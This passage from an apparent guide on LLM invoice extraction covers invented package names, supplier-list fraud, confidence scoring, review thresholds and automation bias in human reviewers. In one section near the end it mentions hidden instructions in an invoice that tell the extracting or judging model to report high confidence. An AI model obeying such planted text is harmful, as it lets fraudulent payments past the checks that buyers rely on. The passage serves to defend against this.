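The models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware. The registries had removed the malware, and npm had replaced 13 of the packages with placeholders so nobody else could take those names. Similarly, a buyer can mark a fraudulent supplier as blocked instead of deleting its record, so that nobody adds it again by mistake.

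*PackMonitor* (2026) describes a way to stop models from inventing package names by monitoring each one as the model writes it. This can ensure that the package exists, but not that it is safe.

In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) added a second check, mainly for whether a package lists maintainers and links to its source code. In tests with two older Llama models, their system raised 179 alarms. Half were for names that already existed on PyPI, so an existence check would have missed them.

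Many of those alarms may have been false. Six names account for 54 of the 90 alarms about existing packages, and programmers correctly use all six in their code to load well-known packages. For example, the package Pillow is loaded under the name PIL. A program that loads PIL is correct, even though someone who tries to install "pil" may get the wrong package.

Churilov's earlier results had the same problem. After he checked the live registries and allowed for such aliases, every model's rate of invented names fell by about a fifth. For Claude Haiku 4.5, 296 names no longer counted as invented. Of these, 189 were aliases of real packages and 51 were packages missing from an out-of-date list.

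An alias table can create a security hole. The package opencv-python is imported as "cv2", and an attacker could register a separate package called "cv2". Software that checks its alias table first might approve "cv2" because opencv-python is genuine, and the programmer would then install the attacker's package. Raj and Sahu avoid this by consulting the table only when the name does not exist on PyPI. Software can also avoid it by installing the package named in the stored record, which for "cv2" is opencv-python.

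Churilov's figures also show that a close match means little on a very long list. The two registries hold about five million names. Of the 104 names that all five models invented, 54 are one edit away from a real package's name and 81 are within two edits.

### Requests to change the list

If the software pays whatever account is on file, an attacker who changes the record receives every later payment to that supplier. Attackers can do this through *business email compromise*, in which a criminal breaks into or imitates a company's email account to obtain money. The criminal might write as the supplier and ask the buyer to update its records with a new bank account.

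The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center, IC3 (2026), received 24,768 complaints about business email compromise in 2025. A law firm's summary, Adams and Reese's *FBI Releases 2025 Internet Crime Report*, puts the losses at $3.046 billion. That averages about $123,000 per complaint. The same summary lists 21,442 complaints and $2.77 billion in losses for 2024. Only investment fraud cost victims more in 2025, according to IC3, and CyberScoop reports that most of the money was sent by wire transfer. The totals include scams that don't involve changed bank details, and they exclude unreported cases.

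The software that reads documents should not have permission to edit the list. If it did, text in an invoice could change the stored account, and the lookup would offer no protection. When the software finds new bank details, it can open a request for a person to consider. One employee should enter the change and another approve it, and neither should be able to release payments.

Before anyone approves the change, the buyer needs to confirm it through a channel the sender does not control, which is called *out-of-band confirmation*. Usually the buyer calls the supplier on a phone number that was on file before the request arrived. The buyer can't rely on a phone number in the request or on an email reply, because either may lead to the attacker.

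The buyer has to make the call, since an incoming call proves little. The FBI warns that criminals can use AI-written emails and cloned voices to request wire payments, according to CU Times' *New FBI Report Shows Internet Crimes Continued to Soar in 2025* (2026). Asking the supplier to read out the new account number is also better than reading it to them and waiting for a yes.

The phone number on file needs as much protection as the bank account number. Otherwise, an attacker could ask the buyer to update the phone number in March and the bank account in April, then answer when the buyer calls to verify the new account.

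Waiting, say, ten days before the first payment to a new account gives the real supplier time to object. This only works if the buyer tells the supplier about the change, preferably by phone or letter in case the attacker is reading the supplier's email. The wait often doesn't make the payment late, because many invoices allow 30 days. The buyer can also apply the low payment limit for new suppliers until the first payment has arrived safely.

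If the supplier confirms that it has changed banks, the buyer updates the record and pays. In the example of the replaced account, the supplier would deny the change, and the buyer would discover the fraud before losing any money. The call fails as a check if someone at the supplier is involved in the fraud, or if the clerk records the call without making it.

### Name checks by banks

Banks can also check whether a new account belongs to the right person or company. UK banks do this through a service called Confirmation of Payee. The payer enters a name and account details, and the payer's bank asks the recipient's bank whether they belong together. The payer then sees a match, a close match or no match, but can go ahead regardless. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Confirmation of Payee* (2021) states that the check runs when a payer adds a new payee or changes an existing payee's account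 details. For a buyer, this is also when someone updates the supplier list.

The regulator ordered the UK's six largest banking groups to introduce the service, and most of their accounts had it by July 2020. Payments sent to the wrong account by mistake then fell as a share of all payments. The effect on fraud is less clear. The kinds of scam that the check should prevent kept increasing during 2020, although the pandemic may have contributed. Between the third and fourth quarters, fewer of these scams sent money to firms with the check and more sent it to firms without it, apparently because criminals had moved to accounts that could not be checked.

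Some victims paid despite a "no match" result because the fraudster had given them a convincing reason to ignore it. Others paid after a match because the fraudster had persuaded them to send the money to an account whose name passed the check.

Citing the regulator's figures, the consumer group Which? wrote in 2022 that the check had cut the value of these scams by 10% relative to firms that did not offer it. Some scams had moved from one group of firms to the other, so this comparison probably overstates the fall in total fraud. In 2018, the regulator had forecast that the check could prevent about £150 million of losses a year. In *Extending Confirmation of Payee coverage* (2022), it claimed only "some evidence" that the check had slowed the rise in some scams.

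The service may work better now that criminals have fewer ways to avoid it. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Compliance report on Specific Direction 17* (2025) says it covers over 99% of organisations that send Faster Payments, the UK's system for quick bank transfers, and handles more than two million checks a day. But Frontier Economics' independent evaluation of UK policies against these scams did not measure the service's effect, and its *Independent APP scams evaluation final report presentation* lists the service as out of scope. In *Payment scam policies reduce fraud and improve consumer protection*, the firm reports that losses fell by about 21% after a rule in October 2024 required payment firms to reimburse victims, so recent improvements cannot be due to name checks alone.

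The EU's Instant Payments Regulation has required banks in the euro area to offer a similar check since October 2025, for both ordinary and instant transfers in euros. Companies can opt out when they submit many payments as a single batch, which is how accounts departments often pay invoices. A company that opts out should still check each account once, when it adds the account to its list. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Fraud prevention is key during International Fraud Awareness Week* describes the EU's version as a result of the UK's success, but gives no figures on how well the EU's version works.

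Name checks also raise false alarms. The Transparency Task Force's *TTF Response to PSRs Consultation on Confirmation of Payee* (2021) points out that many people and businesses have accounts in names they don't use day to day. An honest supplier that uses a trading name may therefore fail the check. A fraudster may also pass it if their company has almost the same name as the supplier. A match is useful alongside the phone call but is a poor replacement for it.

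### What a list costs

A strict list holds up every legitimate new supplier as well as the fraudsters. Suppose a buyer adds 200 suppliers a year and 100 existing suppliers change banks. If each confirmation takes half an hour, the work takes 150 hours a year and costs $6,000 at $40 an hour. The checks would pay for themselves if they prevented one loss every 20 years, assuming a loss of $123,000, the average in the FBI's figures. The average for all attacks may be lower, because victims are probably more likely to report large losses, but the work still looks cheap for a company that pays large invoices.

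Maintaining aliases takes more work than it seems, and adding more helps less and less. Raj and Sahu's alias table has 24 entries, but their 300 test prompts used only four of them. Churilov's table of about 1,157 names still missed some of the rarer ones. Each new alias also slightly raises the chance that two suppliers will share a name, so somebody has to approve it as carefully as a new supplier.

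Lists work best where the same values recur. A manufacturer pays many of the same suppliers every month, but an insurer pays new claimants every day, so holding every payment to an unknown account would stop most of its payments. The insurer could instead collect bank details when a customer takes out the policy, before there is a claim payment to redirect.

A long queue of held invoices also puts pressure on staff to add suppliers without checking them. If they do, a fraudster can get onto the list just by sending an invoice.

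## Deciding which values a person must see

Using a model to extract values from invoices saves little work if someone has to reread every invoice, so the buyer has to choose which values a person checks. A value can need review because it failed a rule, because the system has low confidence in it, or because a mistake in it would have serious consequences.

| Case | Has a rule failed? | Is confidence low? | Is the consequence large? |
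|---|---|---|---|
| Lost decimal point | Yes, the sum and the supplier's ceiling | Perhaps | Yes, €480,000 is above the €10,000 that software may approve |
| Subtotal taken for total | Yes, the sum and the label | Perhaps | No |
| Replaced account | Yes, the account is not the one on file | No | Yes, it could redirect every later payment |
| Raised price | No, unless the buyer recorded the agreed price | No | No |

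The software should test each reason for human review separately, because a high score on one can hide a problem with another. If the subtotal and tax don't add up to the total, a person should see those values even if the confidence is 99%.

Averages across fields have the same weakness. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (Lonkar, 2026), a theoretical paper without test data, proves that any weighted average can rank a system above another that does better on a critical field. For example, an invoice with nine perfect fields and a wrong total averages 0.9, higher than one that scores 0.85 on all ten fields.

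### Coverage and selective risk

*Coverage* is the share of values that the software accepts without human review. *Selective risk* is the error rate among those accepted values. If the software accepts every value whose confidence score *c* is at least a threshold *t*, the formulas are:

coverage = P(*c* ≥ *t*) = accepted values / all values

selective risk = P(wrong | *c* ≥ *t*) = wrong accepted values / accepted values

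Suppose a model extracts 1,000 totals and gets 20 wrong. If the software accepts 800 of them, including four wrong ones, coverage is 80% and selective risk is 0.5%. The other 16 errors are among the 200 totals that go to a person.

Neither number is useful alone. A system can reach a very low selective risk by accepting almost nothing, or full coverage by accepting everything.

Raising the threshold never increases coverage, but as Lonkar points out, it doesn't always lower selective risk. If the four wrong totals have the highest scores, a stricter threshold that accepts only 400 totals doubles the selective risk to 1%. The buyer therefore has to measure how well the scores separate right values from wrong ones.

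### Five signals of confidence

| Signal | How the software gets it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Asks the model for a number with each value | Models often give high numbers to wrong values |
| Token probabilities | Reads how likely the model found each piece of its answer | Some providers don't supply them |
| Agreement between runs | Repeats the extraction and compares the answers | The same mistake can appear every time |
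| A second model | Has another model extract or judge the value | Both models may make the same mistake |
| Source support | Looks for the value and its label in the document | A real number may come from the wrong line |

Researchers often compare signals by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct value gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

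Jin and colleagues tested stated confidence on invoices and advertising orders, and it did poorly, with an AUROC of 0.55 to 0.74. For example, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite gave a confidence of 0.94 when it returned a printing time as an invoice's date of issue.

The signal's quality also depends on the model. On receipts, Gurram measured 0.845 for Claude Sonnet 5 and 0.610 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Much of that gap arose because the models filled different fields. On the fields both filled, the scores were 0.691 for Sonnet and 0.621 for Haiku.

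Token probabilities measure how likely the model was to write the characters it wrote, not whether the value is right. A model that wrongly copies €4,000.00 from the subtotal line can give every digit a probability near 1. A correct value can also get a low probability if there are several ways to write it, such as "USA" or "United States". Goh and Mueller found that average token probability detected errors well for some models and badly for others. They couldn't test it on GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro because these probabilities weren't available for either model.

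### Errors that repeat in every run

Repeating an extraction reveals random errors. If a model has a 5% chance of getting a total wrong in each run, and the runs are independent, five runs will all be wrong only about three times in ten million.

But many errors have a cause that stays the same between runs. An invoice may label its total "Balance" and its subtotal "Amount", or the prompt may not explain which one the buyer wants. The model could then return €4,000.00 all five times, and the wrong total would look safe because the runs agreed.

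Jin and colleagues ran each extraction five times, four of them with some randomness. Agreement between runs had an AUROC of 0.54 to 0.73 and was no better overall than the model's stated confidence, which needs only one run. With selective risk limited to 10%, the software could accept at most 0.4% of values based on agreement alone.

A second model from another company is less likely to repeat the first one's mistakes, and in the same study its agreement with the first was one of the more useful signals. Comparing models still fails when the input itself causes the mistake. All three models that read Li's misleading spreadsheet returned the same false total, so comparing their answers would not have revealed the error.

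### Using a second model as a judge

A second model can also judge an existing answer instead of extracting the value again. Goh and Mueller's method, CONSTRUCT, makes five calls to a judging model at the same time. Each call includes the original instruction, the document, the schema and the extracted values:

1. One call asks for an argument that the answer is wrong, then for a score for the whole document.
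2. One asks for a score from 0 to 100 for each field.
3. One asks for a verbal rating of each field, from "Certain" (1) to "Likely Incorrect" (0).
4. Two calls, with different wording, ask for a list of suspicious fields and then a score for the whole document. A listed field gets 0.1 and any other field gets 0.9.

The software converts all scores to a scale from 0 to 1. A field's final score is the plain average of its four scores. Suppose the total on the worked invoice gets 0.30 and 0.25 from the two rating calls, and only one of the last two calls lists it as suspicious. Its final score is (0.30 + 0.25 + 0.1 + 0.9) / 4, or about 0.39.

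CONSTRUCT uses a different kind of average for the document's score, because one wrong field makes the document wrong. For each of the two rating calls, it takes the harmonic mean of the field scores, which is the number of fields divided by the sum of 1/score. If nine fields score 0.95 and one scores 0.05, the harmonic mean is 0.34, while the ordinary mean is 0.86. CONSTRUCT then averages these two results with the three whole-document scores from the other calls.

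Goh and Mueller tested the method on the output of five models, with the small GPT-4.1-mini as the judge. The method had a higher AUROC than token probabilities or a single judging call on all four of their document-level tasks. It was also better at finding wrong fields than a judge that made a separate call for each field, which becomes expensive with 50 fields. Leaving out any one of the five calls lowered the AUROC by 3–6%, and adding more calls raised it by less than 1%.

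Goh and Mueller's employer sells this kind of scoring, and their comparison may overstate its advantage. They adapted the competing judge's prompt from one for general chat answers, so it covers helpfulness, depth and creativity as well as accuracy. That advantage might have been smaller if the prompt had covered only whether the values match the document.

Their examples also suggest that field scores are more useful than document scores. In the claim where GPT-4.1-mini invented an insured object, that field scored 0.25 and the others 0.95, but the whole document scored 0.64.

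### Combining the signals

The signals fail in different ways, so combining them can work much better than using one. Jin and colleagues trained a model on 34 features, including stated confidence, image quality, the value's position on the page, and agreement with a second model. Its AUROC ranged from 0.91 to nearly 1. The table shows the share of values it could accept at three limits on selective risk:

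| Documents | 5% limit | 10% limit | 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real invoices | 28% | 49% | 67% |
| Synthetic invoices | 68% | 72% | 82% |
| Advertising orders | 41% | 71% | 84% |

With stated confidence alone, the software could accept between 0.1% and 7% of values at the 10% error limit, so the improvement is large. But a payment system can't tolerate one wrong total in ten, and on real invoices, lowering the limit to 5% cut coverage by almost half.

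Layout helps less with a new supplier, so more of its values will go to review. This is sensible because a new supplier also has no price history.

Combining signals with the wrong formula can do harm. In *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction*, Saka (2026) tested this on a different task, predicting whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. Claude Opus 4.8 scored each paragraph of a case, and the software combined the scores using formulas, one of which treated every paragraph as independent evidence.

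The ranking of cases hardly changed, with an AUROC of 0.82 compared with 0.83 for the model's own overall estimate. But the average gap between predicted probability and actual frequency rose from 16 to 46 percentage points. A simple average of the paragraph scores left the gap at 16 points. Saka, who works for a legal AI company, attributes the increase to the training data, where violations made up 90% of cases, compared with only half in the test data.

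An extracted value with a score of 0.95 may not have a 95% chance of being right, even if values with higher scores are usually more likely to be right. The buyer has to set the threshold for human review by checking how often values with each score were wrong.

### Setting the threshold with the add-one rule

To set a threshold, the buyer needs past documents for which someone has recorded the right values. The *add-one rule* picks the lowest threshold that satisfies this condition:

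(1 + wrong values at or above the threshold) / (1 + all values at or above it) ≤ target

Suppose the buyer has 1,000 labelled values and wants a selective risk of at most 10%:

| Threshold | Values accepted | Of these, wrong | Result of the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 199 | 3 | 2% |
| 0.90 | 399 | 19 | 5% |
| 0.80 | 599 | 59 | 10% |
| 0.70 | 699 | 97 | 14% |

The rule chooses 0.80, which gives a coverage of about 60%. If no threshold meets the target, every value goes to review.

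Adding one to both numbers treats the next value as if it were wrong, which prevents a tiny sample from looking perfect. Eight correct values out of eight give 1/9, or 11%, so they can't meet a 10% target. A 1% target needs at least 99 accepted values with no errors.

If new values resemble the labelled ones, the rule keeps selective risk at or below the target on average. The risk can still exceed the target for a particular buyer, for example if their labelled sample happens to contain unusually easy documents.

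### Why the rule fails on documents

Gurram tested the rule on the same 800 receipts used to test source matching and found three ways it can go wrong. Only 49% of the 13,859 values in the main data set matched the answer key. Some of the tests used an earlier set of 6,901 values from the same collection. Gurram randomly split the receipts in half 40 times, each time setting the threshold on one half and measuring the error rate on the other.

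Errors cluster by document, so ten fields from one receipt provide less evidence than ten from different receipts. On these receipts, 1,000 fields provided only about as much evidence as 465 independent ones. With a 10% target, the average selective risk was 10.5%, but it exceeded the target in half of the 40 tests, so an individual buyer has only about an even chance of meeting the target.

The second problem arises when the buyer fits the confidence score and sets the threshold on the same fields. A flexible scoring model partly overfits those fields, so it separates correct values from incorrect ones better there than on new documents. In the earlier set, this produced coverage of 41.6%, but the selective risk was 12.7% and exceeded the 10% target in 95% of the tests. Fitting the score on one group of receipts and setting the threshold on another reduced coverage to 26.6% and selective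 risk to 9.2%.

The third problem is tied scores, because a threshold has to accept all values with the same score or none of them. In one run, a skipped processing step set one signal to zero for every field, which left only 257 different scores. The smallest group the software could accept contained 245 fields, and 11.4% of them were wrong, so no threshold met the target. Stated confidence can also produce ties. For example, Claude Haiku 4.5 used only 13 different numbers to state its confidence.

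### What a stronger guarantee costs

A buyer may want more than a good average. Statistical tests can choose a threshold that meets the target with 90% confidence, but they accept fewer values. Gurram compared several versions on the 13,859 values, all with a 10% target:

| Guarantee | Coverage | Selective risk | Tests above 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| On average | 31.8% | 9.6% | 47.5% |
| 90% confidence, if fields are independent | 17.1% | 6.8% | 2.5% |
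| 90% confidence, corrected for clustering | 14.0% | 5.1% | 0% |
| 90% confidence, counting documents instead of fields | 6.0% | 2.0% | 0% |

Only the last version fits how errors actually occur, but it accepted just 6% of fields, and in 19 of the 40 tests it accepted none. It also limits the average error rate per document, which can differ from the error rate across all fields. The results in the first row came from a more powerful scoring model than the others, so the stronger guarantee explains only part of the fall in coverage.

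More labelled documents and a more accurate extractor should help. On a collection of forms where 68% of values were right, the on-average version accepted 49% of them. Jin and colleagues also guarantee meeting their target with high confidence, but they appear to count fields rather than documents, so clustering may weaken that guarantee too.

Setting separate thresholds for values with weak, medium and strong source support sometimes helps. With a simple score, it raised Gurram's coverage from 12.8% to 21.2%, because the software no longer applied one strict threshold to every value. It gave no reliable gain with Claude Haiku 4.5 or an open Qwen model, or when the scoring model already used source support effectively.

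In a human audit, three people independently checked 149 of the values that a version of the on-average method had accepted. They found two errors, or 1.3%, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.2% to 4.8%. The error rate estimated from the automatic labels was 9.7%.

Gurram attributes the difference to overly harsh automatic labeling, since 21% of the receipt values labeled wrong were actually right. That can't fully explain it, because removing 21% of the errors would only lower the error rate from 9.7% to about 7.7%. The labels may have been especially unreliable for accepted values, or the sample may have been unusual. Either way, a buyer should have people check some of the labels before reducing coverage to meet a target.

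### Routing by consequence

A single threshold for every field makes little sense when some mistakes cost much more than others. Lonkar derives a simple rule. Let *q* be the chance that the value is right, *L* the loss if it is wrong, *c* the cost of a review and *r* the chance that the value is still wrong afterwards. Accepting the value costs (1 − *q*)*L* on average, and reviewing it costs *c* + *rL*. Review is therefore cheaper when:

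*q* < 1 − *r* − *c*/*L*

Suppose a review costs €2 and leaves a 0.5% chance of error:

| Field | Loss if wrong | Review if the chance of being right is below |
|---|---|---|
| Internal cost category | €20 | 89.5% |
| Delivery date | €200 | 98.5% |
| New bank account | €4,800 | 99.5% |

If an error would cost €2 or less, review never pays.

Lonkar treats *r* as fixed, but a reviewer leaves fewer errors among values that were probably right before review. If we assume instead that the reviewer misses a fifth of the errors, the threshold for the new account rises to about 99.95%.

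It is very hard to show that a confidence score is that accurate. By Lonkar's calculation, showing with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.1% takes about 2,995 independent values, all of them correct, and clustering would raise that number. For a new bank account, it is simpler to require a person to check it every time.

The number of reviewers also limits which threshold the buyer can choose. If no threshold meets the error target within the available staff time, the buyer should hire more reviewers or automate fewer documents. Loosening the threshold to clear the queue would let through more errors than the buyer had decided to accept.

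### When a missing value matters

An empty field may mean that the document has no such value, that the value is illegible, or that the model missed it. Software that stores all three as an empty string, or replaces them with a default, loses the information it needs to decide which fields to send to a person. A missing confidence score is also different from a score of zero.

*Unknown is not normal* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026), a study by an emergency physician, tested a way to decide which missing values matter. A model reads a patient's note and marks each finding as present, absent or unknown, with a quotation as evidence. If the quotation isn't in the note, code changes the finding to unknown. The code then calculates every score that is still possible and asks a clinician only about findings that could change the decision.

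One of the six scores in the study is HEART, which estimates risk in patients with chest pain. A score of 0–3 means low risk, 4–6 moderate and 7 or more high. Suppose the note gives no result for troponin, a blood test for heart damage that adds 0 to 2 points:

| Points from documented findings | Possible total | Possible categories | Ask about troponin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0–2 | Low | No |
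| 2 | 2–4 | Low or moderate | Yes |

Vera Zúñiga compared this method with two alternatives on 1,200 synthetic cases, using a simulated clinician who answered the questions. The first three columns assume that extraction was perfect:

| Policy | Correct category | Questions per case | Patients put in too low a category | Correct category with Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask about every missing value | 99.8% | 1.74 | 0.0% | 99.4% |
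| Ask only if it could change the decision | 99.8% | 0.92 | 0.0% | 99.4% |
| Treat missing as normal | 91.8% | 0.21 | 8.2% | 91.2% |

Asking only the relevant questions cut the number of questions nearly in half without reducing accuracy. Treating missing findings as normal put about one patient in 12 in too low a risk category, which doctors call under-triage.

The exact percentages are probably optimistic. A Claude model wrote the notes, and half the cases lacked enough information by design. When the simulated clinician sometimes gave wrong answers or none, both asking policies fell to 87.0%, mostly because they couldn't reach a decision. Missing information is common in real documents too. Of 584 published case reports, only 52% contained enough information to determine the category, and for HEART the share was 13%.

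The study also tested asking the clinician to confirm low-confidence values that could change the decision. With Claude Haiku 4.5, confirming those with confidence below 0.9 raised accuracy from 99.4% to 99.7% without adding questions overall. Raising the cut-off to 0.99 caught 19 errors instead of nine, but it nearly doubled the number of questions and raised accuracy by less than 0.2 percentage points.

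An accounts department can use the same test. Suppose the buyer requires a purchase order number only for invoices above €5,000. If the number is missing from the €4,800 invoice, nobody needs to look for it. If the supplier raises the price to €5,900, the missing number affects whether the buyer may pay, so a person should see the invoice.

### How much work review creates

Suppose the buyer receives 10,000 invoices. At the earlier rate of 2% wrong values in ten independent fields, about 1,829 of them contain at least one error. Assume that the checks flag 90% of these, and also flag 5% of the correct invoices:

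| | With an error | Correct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged for review | 1,646 | 409 | 2,055 |
| Accepted automatically | 183 | 7,762 | 7,945 |
| Total | 1,829 | 8,171 | 10,000 |

Reviewers have to look at 2,055 invoices, which takes about 103 hours at three minutes each. Counted by invoice, coverage is 79% and selective risk is 2.3%.

Reviewers miss some flagged errors. If they miss a fifth of them, 329 wrong invoices get through in addition to the 183 that the checks never flagged, for a total of about 512. The *escape rate*, the share of errors that pass every check including human review, is then 28%, again counted by invoice.

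In this example, careless review lets through more errors than weak flagging does. Flagging 95% of errors instead of 90% would leave about 439 wrong invoices, while halving the share of flagged errors that reviewers miss would leave about 348.

As the model improves, false alarms make up a larger share of the invoices that reviewers see. If 99.8% of fields are right, only about 198 invoices contain an error, but the checks still flag 5% of the correct ones. Reviewers then see about 668 invoices, and nearly three-quarters of them are false alarms. The buyer should therefore adjust the checks that raise the most false alarms so that they flag fewer correct invoices as models improve.

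### Why manipulation rarely lowers confidence

Confidence signals estimate whether the model read the document correctly. The model read both the replaced account and the raised price correctly. Each value is on the page beside the right label, repeated runs agree, and a second model finds no error. A high score is therefore accurate, even though the payment would be a mistake.

Position on the page doesn't help much either, because a criminal who edits a real invoice keeps the supplier's layout.

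Hidden instructions might lower confidence if they make the model's answers less consistent, but a buyer can't rely on this because an attacker can also instruct the model to report high confidence. A judging model that reads the same document may follow the hidden instructions too.

The statistical guarantees assume that future documents resemble the labelled ones, so they don't cover attackers, who can keep sending whatever gets through.

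For this reason, high confidence should never exempt a value from review when a rule has failed or the consequence is large.

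## Organising human review so that it catches errors

Human reviewers are most useful when they know, or can find out, something that isn't in the document. Software can already compare a total with the page, and it doesn't get tired. A reviewer may know that an unusually large printing bill is correct because the marketing department ordered extra catalogues. They can also phone the supplier or ask the colleague who placed the order.

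What a reviewer can catch depends on what they have in front of them. This is how an attentive reviewer would do on the example invoice:

| What the reviewer has | Lost decimal point | Subtotal taken for total | Replaced account | Raised price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the total and account the model returned | Probably, because €480,000 looks odd | Misses | Misses | Misses |
| Also the page | **Caught** | **Caught** | Misses | Misses |
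| Also the supplier's record | **Caught** | **Caught** | **Caught** | Probably misses |
| Also the purchase order | **Caught** | **Caught** | **Caught** | **Caught** |

A reviewer who has only the model's output and a doctored file can confirm only that the two match. The reviewer also has to see the page as an image of the original file. If the screen shows the extracted text instead, any difference between that text and the original will lead the reviewer to make the same mistakes as the model.

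A reviewer who calls the supplier will discover the replaced account but not the raised price, because the supplier is the one overcharging and will confirm the bill. To check the price, the reviewer needs to ask whoever agreed it.

### How often people accept wrong values

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds evidence of it among people working with AI, including in medical diagnosis, though its strength seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

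*Trusting the Tool* (2026), which summarises earlier research on people, separates two kinds of error. In an error of commission, someone follows wrong advice, for example by approving a wrong total. In an error of omission, they miss a problem the software didn't flag. A reviewer might correct a highlighted total but overlook the wrong due date below it.

The experiment closest to invoice review is in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025). In it, 2,784 people recruited online checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. Each screen showed a table and a value that an AI had supposedly extracted from it. The researchers had chosen the values themselves, imitating errors that language models had made on the same kind of table. Each person checked ten values. The results cover the last seven, four of which were wrong.

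| Error in the suggested value | Similar error on an invoice | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong digits | Misread total | 82% |
| A real number from the wrong year or category | Subtotal taken for total | About 77% |
| A number that breaks a rule in the instructions | Amount with tax where the buyer wants it without | 31% |

People missed about a fifth of the errors that they could have found by looking, and most of the errors that they could have found only by applying a rule. They also rejected some correct values. The suggestion for a table from BlackBerry was correct, but only 21% of people gave the right answer, because recognising it required knowing two ways to count emissions from electricity. A reviewer without the necessary knowledge can therefore replace a correct value with a wrong one.

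The participants were not trained clerks. All of them saw a suggested value, and without a group that worked from the tables alone, the experiment can't show how many misses came from automation bias and how many from difficult tables.

Beck and colleagues also varied how much effort it took to reject a value. Half the participants had to type the correct value whenever they rejected one. They rejected fewer values, so they let more wrong ones through but also changed fewer correct ones, and their overall accuracy was similar (68%, compared with 66% for the others). For a payment system, the result is worse than the similar accuracy suggests, because paying a wrong invoice usually costs more than questioning a correct one. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the values and another correct them.

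A bonus of £0.75 for the most accurate tenth of participants made no difference, though it may have been too small or too hard to win. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who liked it, but they also rejected more correct values.

### Evidence that review helps

Checking a model's draft can be as accurate as extracting everything by hand. Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared the two during six systematic reviews, which are studies that collect the results of many medical trials. In one process, a person checked values that Claude had extracted. In the other, people did all the work. The comparison covered 9,341 values from 63 studies:

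| | Claude, then a human check | People only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 91.0% | 89.0% |
| Major errors | 2.5% | 2.7% |

The assisted process also saved a median of 41 minutes per study. It used Claude models no newer than 3.5 Sonnet, so current models would probably leave fewer errors for the reviewer to find.

This is good evidence for review by people who know the subject and are reading the source anyway. It doesn't show how many of Claude's errors the reviewers caught, because the comparison had no group of unchecked values. Missed values were the most common error in both processes. A reviewer who checks only the values on the screen has no prompt to look for missing ones, so the screen should also list the fields the model left empty.

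### When errors are rare

People are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. In a 2005 experiment that Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner reported in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, volunteers looked for tools in pictures resembling airport X-rays. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did.

The effect may be smaller for invoices, since a reviewer who knows where the total is doesn't have to search a cluttered picture for it. But the experiment is a reason to be careful with Beck and colleagues' finding that reviewers caught 77–82% of errors. More than half of the values in their test were wrong, and a reviewer who meets one wrong value in 50 may well catch a smaller share.

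A low error rate is a reason not to have someone reread every invoice. If a good model gets 2% of invoices wrong, a person who reads them all will find nothing wrong with 49 out of 50. Checks that select suspicious invoices give the reviewer fewer to read, and a larger share of those will contain errors.

*Double–blind control of the data manager doesn't have any impact*, a study of data entry from questionnaires, compared random checks with checks of entries that electronic filters flagged as suspicious. For age, a random check of 800 entries found one error, while 11 of the 416 flagged entries were wrong, about 20 times the rate. For the number of children, filtering raised the error rate among checked entries from 1.1% to 5.4%. The filter for age at marriage produced many false alarms and no clear improvement.

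### Reading the value twice

In *double entry*, two people type the same data independently, or one person types it twice, and software compares the results. Clinical researchers have used it for decades to find typing mistakes.

For *Comparing the Accuracy and Speed of Four Data-Checking Methods* (2019), Barchard, Freeman and colleagues typed up 20 data sheets with deliberate errors and asked 412 students to find and correct them. Each student used one of four methods: typing the data again, comparing the typed version with the sheets by eye, reading the data aloud to a partner, or reading it aloud alone. Typing the data again was substantially more accurate than the other three methods, but slower.

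This is probably because typing a value requires reading it, while someone comparing two values can glance at both and see what they expect. On most review screens, people compare values by eye.

The students who made errors with double entry had all matched the two entries to each other instead of to the original sheet, and some introduced new errors in doing so. Barchard and colleagues suggest giving mismatches to a new person.

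Field data in *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* suggest how much double entry can find. Across the four study sites, between 8% and 44% of participants had at least one entry error. The paper reports an error rate of zero after correction, but that can only mean that no known mismatches remained, because comparing two entries can't reveal a mistake that appears in both.

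Some researchers doubt that double entry is worth the cost. The questionnaire study with the electronic filters calls a second, blind check by the data manager an avoidable expense. *An in-depth report of quality control on Kato-Katz and data entry*, which covers four trials of a drug against intestinal worms, found that double entry removed errors but had little effect on the trials' conclusions. Random errors in a trial often average out, but a buyer loses money on each wrong payment even if the average is right.

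With a language model, the buyer already has the first of the two entries. A reviewer can type the total from the page before seeing the model's answer, and software can compare the two. If the model gets 2% of totals wrong, the reviewer gets 1% wrong and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on two invoices in 10,000. Even then, their totals would probably differ, so the comparison would still reveal an error.

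Independence is the weak point, as it is with a second model, because a confusing label can mislead both readers.

In *The AI-Enabled Scientific Frontier*, Manso, Fu and Thompson (2026) had people extract the data for a database of 2,507 comparisons between scientific methods, then used GPT-4 only to check it, explicitly to avoid automation bias. A person settled any disagreement. The researchers did not measure whether this order made a difference.

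Helms Andersen, Marcussen and colleagues, in *Using Artificial Intelligence Tools as Second Reviewers for Data Extraction*, propose that one person and one AI tool extract the data separately and a second person reconcile the results. The two tools they tested scored between 88.8% and 92.2% on precision, recall and a combined measure. Their output also included seven made-up values, 4% of the total. An independent human reading should expose this kind of error.

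In research on AI advice in general, people relied less on wrong advice if they had to make their own decision first, a technique called *cognitive forcing*. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) and *Trusting the Tool* both cite experiments by Zana Buçinca and colleagues that found this. Cognitive forcing takes time, so a buyer would use it only for fields where a mistake is expensive, such as the total.

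### The overdose at UCSF

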